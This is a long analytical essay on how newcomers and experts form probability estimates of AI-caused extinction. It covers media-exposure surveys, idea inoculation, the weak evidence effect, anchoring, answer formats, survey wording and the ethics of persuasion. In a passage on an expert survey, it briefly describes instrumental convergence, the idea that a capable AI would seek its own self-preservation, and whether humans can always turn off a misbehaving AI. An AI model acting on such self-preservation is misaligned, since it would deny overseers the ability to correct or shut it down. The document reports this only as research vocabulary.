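Even a reliable difference between newcomers and experts would concern only the immediate effect. People who raise their estimates by 12 points in an hour might lower them just as much after an hour with a good sceptic. Their greater confidence suggests they might be harder to sway, but this was not tested with a second speaker.

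### News articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory also questioned people before and after exposure, but used articles and videos from the media. Its average increase from 13.5% to 20.3% combines ten surveys, each of which showed a different item to 50 Americans or Dutch people. Participants also listed three likely causes of human extinction before and after seeing the item. On average, 40% added AI to their list or moved it up, with a range of 26% to 64% across items.

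Many people who have just watched a video about AI ending the human race would probably name AI when asked again what might do so, because they have AI in mind and can guess what the researchers are interested in. The scoring also counted only increases and treated decreases as no effect, so random changes in people's lists would have looked like growing awareness.

A CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warnings did especially well, and one commenter thought Hawking's reputation might be the reason. Another pointed out that most of the video was an interview with the documentary film-maker James Barrat, and that an article mostly about Hawking had not done unusually well.

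In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory carried out a second wave with seven new items. It recruited 350 Americans who had not taken part before, so it repeated the study but did not test whether the effect lasted. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points, depending on the item, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets had more influence, since items from Fox News, which participants trusted least, raised concern least. The probabilities fit this explanation less well. A Fox News video raised them by about 8 points, as much as an article in *The Economist* did. Essays in *Time* produced both the largest increase (11 points) and one of the smallest (about 4). The content must have mattered too. Some of the differences are probably due to chance, with only 50 people per item.

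ChatGPT became famous between the two waves, and at least 80% of participants in every April survey had heard of it. The average rise across the seven items was still about 7.6 points, slightly more than in the first wave. Knowing about a chatbot evidently did not stop people from being affected by hearing that AI might be dangerous, though the waves are hard to compare because they used different items and countries.

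### Experts who do not know the arguments

People who work on AI have not necessarily encountered the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academic researchers. 63% of the experts surveyed had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a capable system will tend to seek things such as self-preservation whatever its final goal is.

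The experts who knew such terms were more concerned. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

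The survey report suggests that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If so, a proper first exposure would worry many of the sceptics. But worry could instead lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and sceptics have little reason to learn the vocabulary of a field they think mistaken. Knowledge of the terms is also an imperfect measure of knowledge of the arguments. A researcher can have thought hard about whether a machine would resist being switched off without having seen the phrase "instrumental convergence".

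A few respondents may also account for much of the correlation. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a single fellowship programme. On a 1-to-5 scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. They also knew the safety terms much better. Even about ten people who differed that much from everyone else on both measures could produce much of a correlation of −0.23.

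Reading about AI safety during the survey did not make the experts clearly more concerned, as it should have if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, one of the four passages was a control that did not mention extinction, and a few minutes of reading gives people little knowledge of a field.

### Whether a weak argument spoils a better one

The survey report also mentions the possibility that public debate often presents cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the Terminator. Some experts may have rejected one of these and never looked at the serious argument. The rationalist community, an online network of people interested in reasoning, many of whom worry about AI, calls this "idea inoculation". Someone who hears a weak or garbled version of an idea and dismisses it is then harder to persuade with a good version.

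The comparison goes back to a blog essay about debunking. In its example, someone tells a Christian that the story of Jesus was copied from the god Mithras. The Christian looks this up, finds it is wrong, and takes the next argument against Christianity less seriously. But the essay mainly argued that people who spend their time refuting moon-landing conspiracies and homeopathy come to think false beliefs are always easy to spot, and stop doubting their own. A later post popularised the name in the community and applied the idea to people who explain something complicated too quickly or badly.

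McGuire's experiments give this less support than the name suggests. His messages refuted the weak objections for the reader, whereas here the listener hears a weak argument and has to find the flaw alone. For the effect to occur, the weak argument must fail to persuade the listener, and that failure must make a later, better argument less effective.

There is good evidence that weak arguments can do worse than fail. In 2002 Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen reported four experiments in which people heard two sides of a dispute. A case that others had judged to favour one side weakly often made listeners more confident in the opposing side. The researchers proposed that people compare an argument with the least they would expect from a decent case. In the notation of Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, the new belief is

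*P*(after) = *P*(before) + η × (*s* − *R*),

where *s* is the strength of the argument, *R* is the strength the listener expects, and η is how readily the listener changes their mind. Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance, η is 0.5, and they hear an argument with a strength of 0.1. If they expect nothing in particular, *R* is 0 and their belief rises to 25%. If they expect a strength of 0.3, it falls to 10%.

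McKenzie and colleagues also found that a weak case was more likely to backfire when it followed a strong one, presumably because the strong case raised people's expectations. A weak warning about AI would then be most likely to backfire right after a strong sceptical argument, and might not backfire at all if it came first.

In 2011, Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman of Brown University found a similar effect with single statements, which they named the weak evidence effect. In one example, participants estimated the chance that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of the American fleet by 2025. Those who first read that a bill offered buyers a $250 tax credit gave lower estimates than those who did not, although other people judged the tax credit to be evidence in favour.

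Fernbach and colleagues also tested the weak evidence effect with bets. About a month before the 2010 midterm elections, 98 people read about the coming vote, and some also read that a newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate in Colorado (Scharfenberg, 2011, *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*). According to *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, weak positive evidence of this kind made people less willing to gamble on the outcome it supported. The researchers think people concentrate on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Similarly, someone who reads that a chatbot once gave dangerous medical advice, and is then asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction, may think only of bad advice and give a lower estimate than if they had read nothing.

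Barnett and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what people expect of a speaker. They tested it on 723 people with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant can see all five sticks and may show one to a judge. The contestant wins a reward if the judge decides that the sticks' average length is more than five inches. If contestants always show their longest stick, showing a six-inch stick weakens the contestant's case even though it is longer than five inches, because the other four must be six inches or shorter and the average is probably below five.

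Participants first predicted which stick a contestant would show, and later acted as the judge. Some saw only weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick. On a scale where 50 was neutral, those who expected contestants to show their strongest evidence moved to 34.7, against the contestant. Those who did not expect this stayed at 50.1. The weak evidence backfired only among people who assumed nothing stronger was available. Barnett and colleagues did not control what people expected, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they were thinking.

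Fernbach and colleagues had reported an experiment that they believed ruled out this explanation for their own results. Both may be right, since their participants read a statement with no named source, whereas the judges in the stick game knew that the contestant wanted to win. Someone listening to a campaigner on AI risk is more like a judge in the game. If the campaigner's best argument seems to be that a film once depicted the risk, the listener may conclude that there is no better argument.

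The AI Impacts poll is a rough test of whether mediocre arguments for AI risk backfire. Participants gave every argument an average rating between 2 and 3 out of 5, so they did not find the arguments strong. Without counterarguments, their estimates of the risk still rose slightly on average, so such arguments do not generally backfire. They may have backfired for some of the 15% who lowered their estimates, but those decreases could also be noise.

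None of this shows that a weak argument makes people resist a stronger one later. The stick game suggests a reason it might not. A judge who infers from a six-inch stick that none are longer has to drop that inference after seeing a nine-inch stick. In the experiment, the second stick came from the opposing contestant, so nobody saw weak evidence followed by strong evidence for the same side.

### What people keep after rejecting an argument

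In 2002 Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty reported that people who resisted a persuasive message could become more certain of their original opinion, which then helped them resist later messages. This happened only if they thought the message was strong; otherwise their certainty did not change. That makes sense, because resisting a weak argument should give people little evidence that their opinion is sound.

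This is a problem for the simplest version of idea inoculation, which blames arguments that listeners recognise as bad. In later experiments, certainty rose mainly among people who had thought carefully about the message, and only when its source had expertise. A muddled explanation from a friend at a party meets neither condition very well. A respected AI researcher giving a poor interview would be riskier, because listeners might think they had heard the best argument and found an answer to it.

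Certainty does not always make an opinion harder to change, either. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* reports three experiments in which greater certainty made people more resistant to persuasion if their opinion was one-sided, but less resistant if they had mixed feelings. A newcomer who sees serious points on both sides of the argument about AI could therefore become surer of that mixed view and remain easy to persuade. The rise in confidence at Harvard also differs from confidence gained by resisting an argument, because many of those people had accepted the speaker's argument.

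A bad first argument could do harm even if it doesn't leave people certain of their views. Someone who thinks they already know the argument may not bother to read a better version, and someone who heard it from a person who seemed foolish may avoid others who believe it. Experiments that give everyone both messages would miss these effects, just as they miss the selective reading that Druckman and colleagues observed. Campaigners who tell stories of such harm may also be wrong to blame whoever spoke first, because people who say they have heard it all before might have rejected the better version anyway.

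The experiments that established these effects on belief and certainty did not use arguments about AI catastrophe, and the studies of AI risk did not test a weak argument followed by a strong one. A suitable experiment is easy to design, and members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, have proposed one for their own ideas. Students would hear a good speaker, a poor speaker or a talk on an unrelated subject. Two weeks later, researchers would split each group among the same three options.

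The important comparison is between students who hear the poor speaker before the good one and students who hear the unrelated talk first. If idea inoculation is real, the first group should finish less convinced. Suppose a good talk raises estimates of AI risk by 10 points after an unrelated talk but by only 7 after a poor one. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of those groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

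## How a first number and the answer scale change stated probabilities

Many studies of AI risk ask people for a probability, give them something to read or hear, and ask again. The answers can change for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. People may shift their answers towards a number they have just seen, or express the same belief with a different number.

### A number from a wheel

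In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65, although the number on the wheel was unrelated to the question.

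Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. In 2013, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated 13 well-known experiments with 36 samples totaling 6,344 people (*Investigating Variation in Replicability*). They tested anchoring with four questions from a 1995 study.

| Question | Low anchor | High anchor | Average estimate after low anchor | Average estimate after high anchor | Cohen's *d* |
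|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the United States | More than 100 | Fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | More than 2,000 | Less than 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | More than 200,000 | Less than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | More than 1,500 | Less than 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 1.17 |

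All four effects were statistically significant in every sample, and all were larger than the original study's average of 0.93. A difference in procedure may partly explain the larger effects. The LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* explains that the original researchers asked people whether the true figure was above or below the anchor, while the replication told them which it was. Someone who is told that Everest is more than 2,000 feet high may reasonably take this as a hint that it isn't fifteen times higher. People usually hear a number about AI risk from somebody who seems to have a reason for giving it, so it is more like this kind of hint than like a number from the wheel.

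### Whether the belief changes or only the number

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible answer, so they usually stop too soon. Someone who starts at 65% and adjusts down will stop at the top of the range they find plausible, while someone who starts at 10% will stop at the bottom.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that the comparison affects what people remember. To decide whether the answer could be as high as 65%, people look for facts that would make 65% plausible, and those facts are still in mind when they give their own estimate. In one of their experiments, an anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin influenced estimates of its height much more than estimates of its width, which suggests that the anchor's effect doesn't come only from exposure to the number.

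In 2012 Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that an anchor changes how people use the answer scale. A film critic who has just given a masterpiece four stars might give the next film two stars instead of three, while thinking just as well of it. Similarly, a person who has just seen a very small probability might say 5% instead of 20%, while thinking the event just as likely.

This possibility matters most for research on AI risk because a person's answer can change without their belief changing. Someone whose estimate of the chance of extinction falls from 24% to 10% because they have remembered reassuring facts should be less worried. But if the estimate falls only because they now use percentages differently, they will be as worried as before and just as likely to support regulation. Researchers who record only the percentage can't tell which happened.

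Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Fooling with facts* (2019) presents the results of a large online experiment as support for the scale explanation. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and Rinott (2025), in *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)*, favour Mussweiler and Strack's explanation and note that a 2021 attempt to replicate the scale effect failed.

Their own data are more mixed than that suggests. In July 2024 they asked 1,257 Israelis how likely a recession was in the current quarter. Some participants first said whether the likelihood was above or below 10%, and others did the same for 80%. The two groups' average estimates differed by 16 points. Participants then answered two questions about national unemployment, one with a percentage and one by choosing from phrases such as "somewhat increase" and "remain the same". For every point that the anchor added to the estimated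 chance of a recession, the stated chance of rising unemployment went up by about half a point. The anchor had no detectable effect on which phrases people chose. That is roughly what one would expect if the anchor had influenced people's use of percentages more than their view of the economy.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of an answer format on estimates of AI risk. In 2022 it held a four-month tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting events) estimated the chances of various catastrophes. It also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, and later asked people from that sample the questions again in a different form.

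This time the institute first showed them ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning in one's lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The table gives the median answers from the institute's report.

| Who answered | Answer format | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI |
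|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, follow-up | "1 in X", with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median for AI fell from 1 in 50 to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government weighing costs against benefits would make very different decisions depending on which figure it used.

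Argument had far less effect on the tournament's participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. According to an interview with the institute's research director (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*), the experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% between the start and end of the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Experts and superforecasters might also react less than the public to a new answer format, since they have thought more about the subject or about probabilities, but the institute had not tested this as of that interview.

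The follow-up survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one lowered the estimates. The examples probably had some influence. When the institute removed the rarest examples for a further test, several participants chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger points out that they may have misjudged the risk or only wanted to say that it was very low. To separate the two influences, researchers would need to assign people randomly to percentages or "1 in X", with or without examples.

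The percentages are not necessarily closer to people's real beliefs than the smaller numbers are. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has no option between 0% and 1%, so they may say 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely". Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, who then headed the US Federal Trade Commission. In a podcast interview, she described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at perhaps 15%, a number many people would call terrifying.

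Answer options can also influence people when they contain no probabilities. In a 1985 experiment, people reported how much television they watched by choosing from a list of ranges. Fewer of them reported more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option than when it was near the bottom of the list, presumably because they took the middle of the list to be normal. Klein and colleagues replicated this effect too, with a *d* of 0.49. The effect may help explain the low estimates from people who chose ranges by pressing buttons in the AI Impacts poll.

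Researchers can look for a better format by testing several on events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning, and seeing which produces the most accurate answers. The institute had begun these tests by 2024, and Karger reported early signs that some formats worked better. Morris (2023) writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people often treat a tiny probability as zero, but overestimate it once someone asks them to think about it. The institute proposed, among other methods, asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. But a standard anchoring experiment begins with the same kind of question, so the choice of comparison could affect the answer.

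### How wording changes experts' answers

The most widely quoted expert figures come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Katja Grace and colleagues randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause this, the second added "within the next 100 years", and the third was about the probability that human inability to control AI would cause it.

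The median was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the other two. But losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. The researchers were assigned their questions at random, so the wording probably caused the difference. Naming a specific cause may bring a story to mind and make the outcome easier to imagine, which would fit Mussweiler and Strack's explanation of anchoring.

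The wording had a smaller effect than the doubled median suggests. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. Because most people choose round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when that share passes one half, even if the wording led only about one researcher in ten to give a higher answer.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey addresses the concern that people who say 5% might mean a far smaller probability. It also reports that researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. AI Impacts considers this good evidence that a worried minority did not produce the result. But the medians might also match if 5% were simply a common way of saying "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

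A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows how much the definition of a catastrophe matters. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks and judged that 18 of them had a more than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if current practices continued. The examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a cyberattack could cause losses of that size without endangering humanity. It is reasonable that these probabilities are higher than a 5% chance of extinction at any time, because the question was about a different event. But someone who hears only "experts see a more than 10% chance of catastrophe" could easily take it for an estimate of extinction.

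Researchers can also fix either the date or the probability in a question about the future. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, compared these forms in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The survey was about whether AI would ever have subjective experience, the capacity to perceive and feel, rather than about risk. Some participants gave the probability that this would happen by a given year, and others gave the year by which it would reach a given probability.

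The researchers' median probability that AI would have subjective experience by 2100 was 70%, but those asked to name the year in which the probability would reach 90% gave a median of 2100. The public's median probability for 2100 was 60%, yet its median year for 90% was 2075. These gaps may partly arise because people who had to name a year could not answer "never". The public's median probability that AI would never have subjective experience was 25%, and for someone who believes that, the probability never reaches 90%. Once Dreksler and colleagues had fitted a full probability curve to each person's answers, the median forecasts did not differ significantly between the two question forms (*p* = 0.88). Whether people were asked for dates or probabilities therefore mattered little for the middle of the forecasts, but may have mattered a good deal at the upper end.

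### "Experts say 5%"

A listener may treat a quoted expert figure as an anchor, as evidence, or as a guide to how people use the scale. A commenter suggested that the text on expert opinion did so badly in the AI Impacts poll because people first state a higher probability than they believe, then shift it towards the experts' number.

Suppose a listener whose estimate is 24% hears that experts say 5%, and moves a fraction *w* of the way towards that figure:

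new estimate = 24% + *w* × (5% − 24%).

The estimate falls to about 20% if *w* is 0.2 and to 14.5% if *w* is 0.5. A listener who starts at 1% would instead move up, to 1.8% or 3%. Most participants in the AI Impacts poll started above 5%, so the formula predicts that the experts' figure would lower their estimates.

The formula fits anchoring and sensible updating equally well. If the listener is anchoring, a 5 on a wheel of fortune would have had the same effect. If they are updating, they have learned that people who know more about AI give a lower number, which is a good reason to lower their own. A *w* of 0.5 gives the experts' opinion as much weight as the listener's own, which seems modest for someone who has never studied the subject. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling some people that 5% came from experts and others that a computer had picked it at random.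 Any additional shift in the first group would be due to the experts' authority.

The listener may also have learned only how other people use the scale. They may have said 24% to mean "unlikely, but frightening". If they then hear that worried experts say 5%, they might switch to 5% and stay just as frightened, or become more frightened because experts share their fear. This could explain why expert opinion did better in Wilson's pilot study, which asked about concern, than in the AI Impacts poll, which asked for probabilities.

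A speaker can also choose among several true figures from the same survey. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The mean was 19.4% for the question about losing control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. The means are higher than the medians because some researchers gave very high probabilities. With *w* at 0.5, the listener who started at 24% would finish at 14.5% after hearing 5% and at 21.7% after hearing 19.4%.

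The formula gives a more distant number a larger effect, which may be wrong. In a later round of the recession study, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave 1,030 people anchors from 0% to 100%. The average estimate was about 43% for any anchor between 0% and 40%, so an extremely low anchor lowered estimates no more than a moderately low one. But people who know little about AI might find an extreme number harder to dismiss than the study's participants did, since the participants experience their country's economy every day.

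### How long an anchor lasts

Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues surveyed 895 of their participants again an average of 8.8 days later, without showing them an anchor again. Those who had originally seen 80% still gave estimates 4.7 points higher than those who had seen 10%, with a margin of error from roughly 1 to 8 points. The gap had been 16 points in the first survey, so about 29% of it remained. The remaining gap was similar among people who answered after five to nine days and those who answered after ten to fourteen.

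Two earlier studies also found anchoring effects after a week. Mussweiler (2001) saw no apparent decline in the effect, while Kevin Blankenship and colleagues (2008) found a significant one. In Blankenship's study, the effect lasted longer when people had been able to think carefully about their estimate. This resembles Haugtvedt and Wegener's finding that a first message has more influence on people who think it through.

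Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues argue that an effect still visible after several days can't be a momentary change in how people use the scale. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the anchor changed what people believed about the economy. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answer and repeated it to be consistent. A newcomer who once told friends that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 20% might repeat that number for years, even if they had no reason for choosing it.

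None of these follow-ups concerned AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people about extinction twice, but it changed the answer format the second time, so their second answers can't show how long a first number's influence lasts.

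## Telling people about the risk honestly

Anyone explaining AI risk has to choose what to say first, which frame to use and which figures to quote. Each choice can influence what a newcomer believes, so a speaker who wants to be honest needs a way to tell fair influence from unfair.

### Informing and persuading

A speaker may aim to persuade listeners to adopt a view, or to help them understand the evidence, whatever they then decide. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* that these aims often conflict, because the most persuasive message plays down or omits the evidence against it.

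In 2020 Michael Blastland, Alexandra Freeman, Sander van der Linden, Theresa Marteau and David Spiegelhalter proposed five rules for people who want to inform others. The table adds what each rule might mean for AI risk.

| Rule | What the speaker should do | With AI risk, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Help people choose without pushing them towards one option | Explain why some people think the risk is high and others think it is low |
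| Offer balance, not false balance | Give benefits and costs, and show how strong the evidence is | Present both cases, but correct factual errors on either side |
| Disclose uncertainties | Describe them clearly | Give several expert estimates instead of one |
| State evidence quality | Say how good the evidence is | Admit that the estimates are personal judgements |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Answer common misconceptions in advance | Explain that the argument does not require AI to be conscious |

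The last rule seems to contradict the first, since refuting a claim in advance is a way of persuading people not to believe it. The last rule is easiest to defend when the claim is about a matter of fact. Kerr and colleagues followed the rules in a text explaining that COVID-19 vaccines don't alter DNA or affect fertility. Readers who believed otherwise could not have made an informed choice.

Prebunking a disputed argument means taking a side, so a speaker who wants to follow both rules should prebunk only factual errors and present disputed arguments as disputed. The choice of errors still matters, because someone who corrects exaggerations by worried people but not by sceptics can mislead an audience even if every correction is true.

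### What balance does to trust

Kerr and colleagues tested the five rules together in two experiments. In one, run in April 2021 with 1,959 unvaccinated British adults, participants read either a text encouraging vaccination, based on the National Health Service's website, or the balanced version. The two groups rated what they read as about equally trustworthy, at 5.28 and 5.39 on a seven-point scale, and were equally willing to have the vaccine.

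In the second experiment, 1,034 people read about plans for a nuclear power plant. They trusted the balanced text slightly more than one based on the government's arguments (4.92 against 4.70), but those who read the government's arguments supported the plant more. Nobody had stated their support beforehand, so the government's arguments may have raised it, the balanced text may have lowered it, or both. A speaker who wants to inform people has to accept that they may reasonably become less enthusiastic when they learn about real drawbacks.

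In both experiments, the balanced text gained the most trust among people who started out neutral or sceptical, as many newcomers to AI risk presumably do. The people already most favourable to vaccines trusted the persuasive version slightly more. Campaigners who test their messages on fellow campaigners could therefore misjudge how strangers will react.

But people don't always recognise an honest message. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people chose which of four vaccine messages they found most trustworthy. The message that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks was chosen by 28%, and one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk, by 29%. If a vaccine reduces infections from 2 in 100 people to 1 in 100, the absolute reduction is one percentage point and the relative reduction is 50%. Similarly, "the expert estimate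 doubled" sounds more alarming than "the expert estimate rose from 5% to 10%". According to Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy*, Spiegelhalter's group advises speakers to concentrate on deserving trust, since they can't expect to receive it.

### Mentioning the other side's arguments

A one-sided message gives only the speaker's arguments, while a two-sided message also mentions opposing ones. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answered the opposing arguments, and less persuasive if they didn't.

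Daniel O'Keefe's larger 1999 meta-analysis found the same pattern outside advertising, though the differences were small. Messages that answered the opposing arguments also made the speaker more credible. In advertising, mentioning a drawback without answering it raised credibility but made no clear difference to persuasion. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising also found that two-sided messages were more credible.

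Honesty therefore does little to reduce a speaker's persuasiveness when they have a good answer to the main objection. The loss is greater when they don't, because raising an objection without answering it weakens the message. AI Impacts may have seen this effect in its poll, where most people lowered their estimates of the risk after reading an argument followed by unanswered objections.

These findings also give speakers a reason to choose objections they can easily answer. A message that refutes "AI can't be dangerous because it's only a computer" looks fair to a newcomer, who may not know that serious sceptics have better arguments. Speakers can avoid this by asking a well-informed opponent whether they would have chosen the same objection.

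### Admitting uncertainty

In five experiments in 2020, including one on the BBC News website, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found that people who saw a numerical range around a figure noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, if at all. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced trust more. This suggests that speakers who fear losing trust by admitting uncertainty would do better to say "estimates run from below 1% to above 10%" than "nobody really knows", which is also less informative.

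AI risk is a harder case than most in the experiments. A range around an official statistic comes from the limits of measurement, whereas the range for AI catastrophe comes from disagreement among experts. Kerr and colleagues cite studies in which very wide ranges or conflicting information reduced trust. A range still has an advantage over a single figure because it doesn't give newcomers just one number to anchor on.

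Admitting that evidence is weak has a clearer downside. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality trusted it less, and were less willing to wear eye protection, than people who read that it was high quality. This can make a health campaign less persuasive, but people should rely less on weak evidence. They should also rely less on weak forecasts of AI catastrophe, whether the forecasts are high or low. If experts can't reliably forecast extinction, a sceptic can't use their low estimates as proof of safety.

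### Tests for manipulation

Arguing openly for a conclusion isn't dishonest. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as using deception to avoid that process. But speakers can also manipulate people without lying, and philosophers have proposed several tests that cover such cases.

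One test of a persuasion method is whether it would still work if the speaker disclosed it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A campaigner could say, "I'm starting with the argument that convinced me," without losing signatures, but would probably collect fewer after admitting, "I'm starting with your children because frightened parents sign petitions."

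This test misses methods that work even on people who know about them. In a 1996 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues warned people about anchoring, but the anchors still influenced their estimates. A speaker could therefore tell the audience that they were opening with an absurdly high probability to influence them, and still succeed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, adapting an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, ask instead whether someone would be willing to defend a method in public, and few speakers would want to defend using an anchor this way.

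In Robert Noggle's 1996 theory, a speaker manipulates people when he or she tries to give them beliefs, desires or emotions that the speaker considers faulty. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can therefore try to frighten an audience without manipulating it, as long as he or she aims for no more fear than he or she thinks a 10% chance deserves. The message can still be inaccurate, because the speaker may be sincerely mistaken.

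In a 2017 essay, the writer Scott Alexander suggested also judging a method by whether it helps people who are right more than people who are wrong. Open argument should pass this test at least by a little, because listeners can find the mistakes, but a frightening picture can make a false claim as persuasive as a true one.

Alexander's and Noggle's tests can give different results. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advises people to speak about extinction without embarrassment, because listeners copy the speaker's attitude. A confident manner is equally useful to someone who is wrong, so it fails Alexander's test. But it passes Noggle's if the speaker really is confident, because the audience then gets an accurate impression of what the speaker thinks.

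### Extinction first, or jobs and children

Campaigners who worry about extinction disagree about whether to mention it first. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the danger is real, but write that engaging the public on it directly "may not be an optimal strategy, or even a viable one". They would campaign on jobs and children, and use the resulting political pressure to get rules that also make a catastrophe less likely.

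A technology entrepreneur makes a similar case in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and expects people to learn about the larger danger later: "The entry point is proximate but the destination is a fuller, more informed picture." The post cites a preregistered trial by the Social Change Lab, which randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The scores are apparently relative to the top theme, so the 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act.

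The post also contrasts a London protest about extinction, which attracted about 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. But signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a protest. The trial is better evidence, although opening with job losses was less effective in it than in the Seismic Foundation's American test. The most effective opening may therefore vary by country or by how researchers measure it.

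MIRI openly calls on governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It wrote in its 2024 communications strategy, "We are simply telling the truth as we know it." MIRI gives three reasons for this approach: few other organisations speak so frankly, audiences notice when someone is manipulating them, and a weaker message won't motivate the drastic measures it wants. It adds that many people at other organisations agree with it in private but give a watered-down version in public.

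Soares thinks that a watered-down warning can also arouse suspicion. A friend of his helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports, and thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares had wanted the bill to mention extinction more explicitly. Opponents of regulation talked about competition with China and protecting large companies, which he took as a sign that they hadn't understood what the bill was for. He argues that people who expected everyone to die would seem "fishy" if they asked only for annual reports. He admits that the bill's failure fits both his friend's explanation and his own.

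As evidence that frankness works, Soares describes asking seven national security professionals to endorse *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment, and people who agree to read a book with that title may be unusually open to its argument. At the Harvard talk, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%, but most of the audience was already interested.

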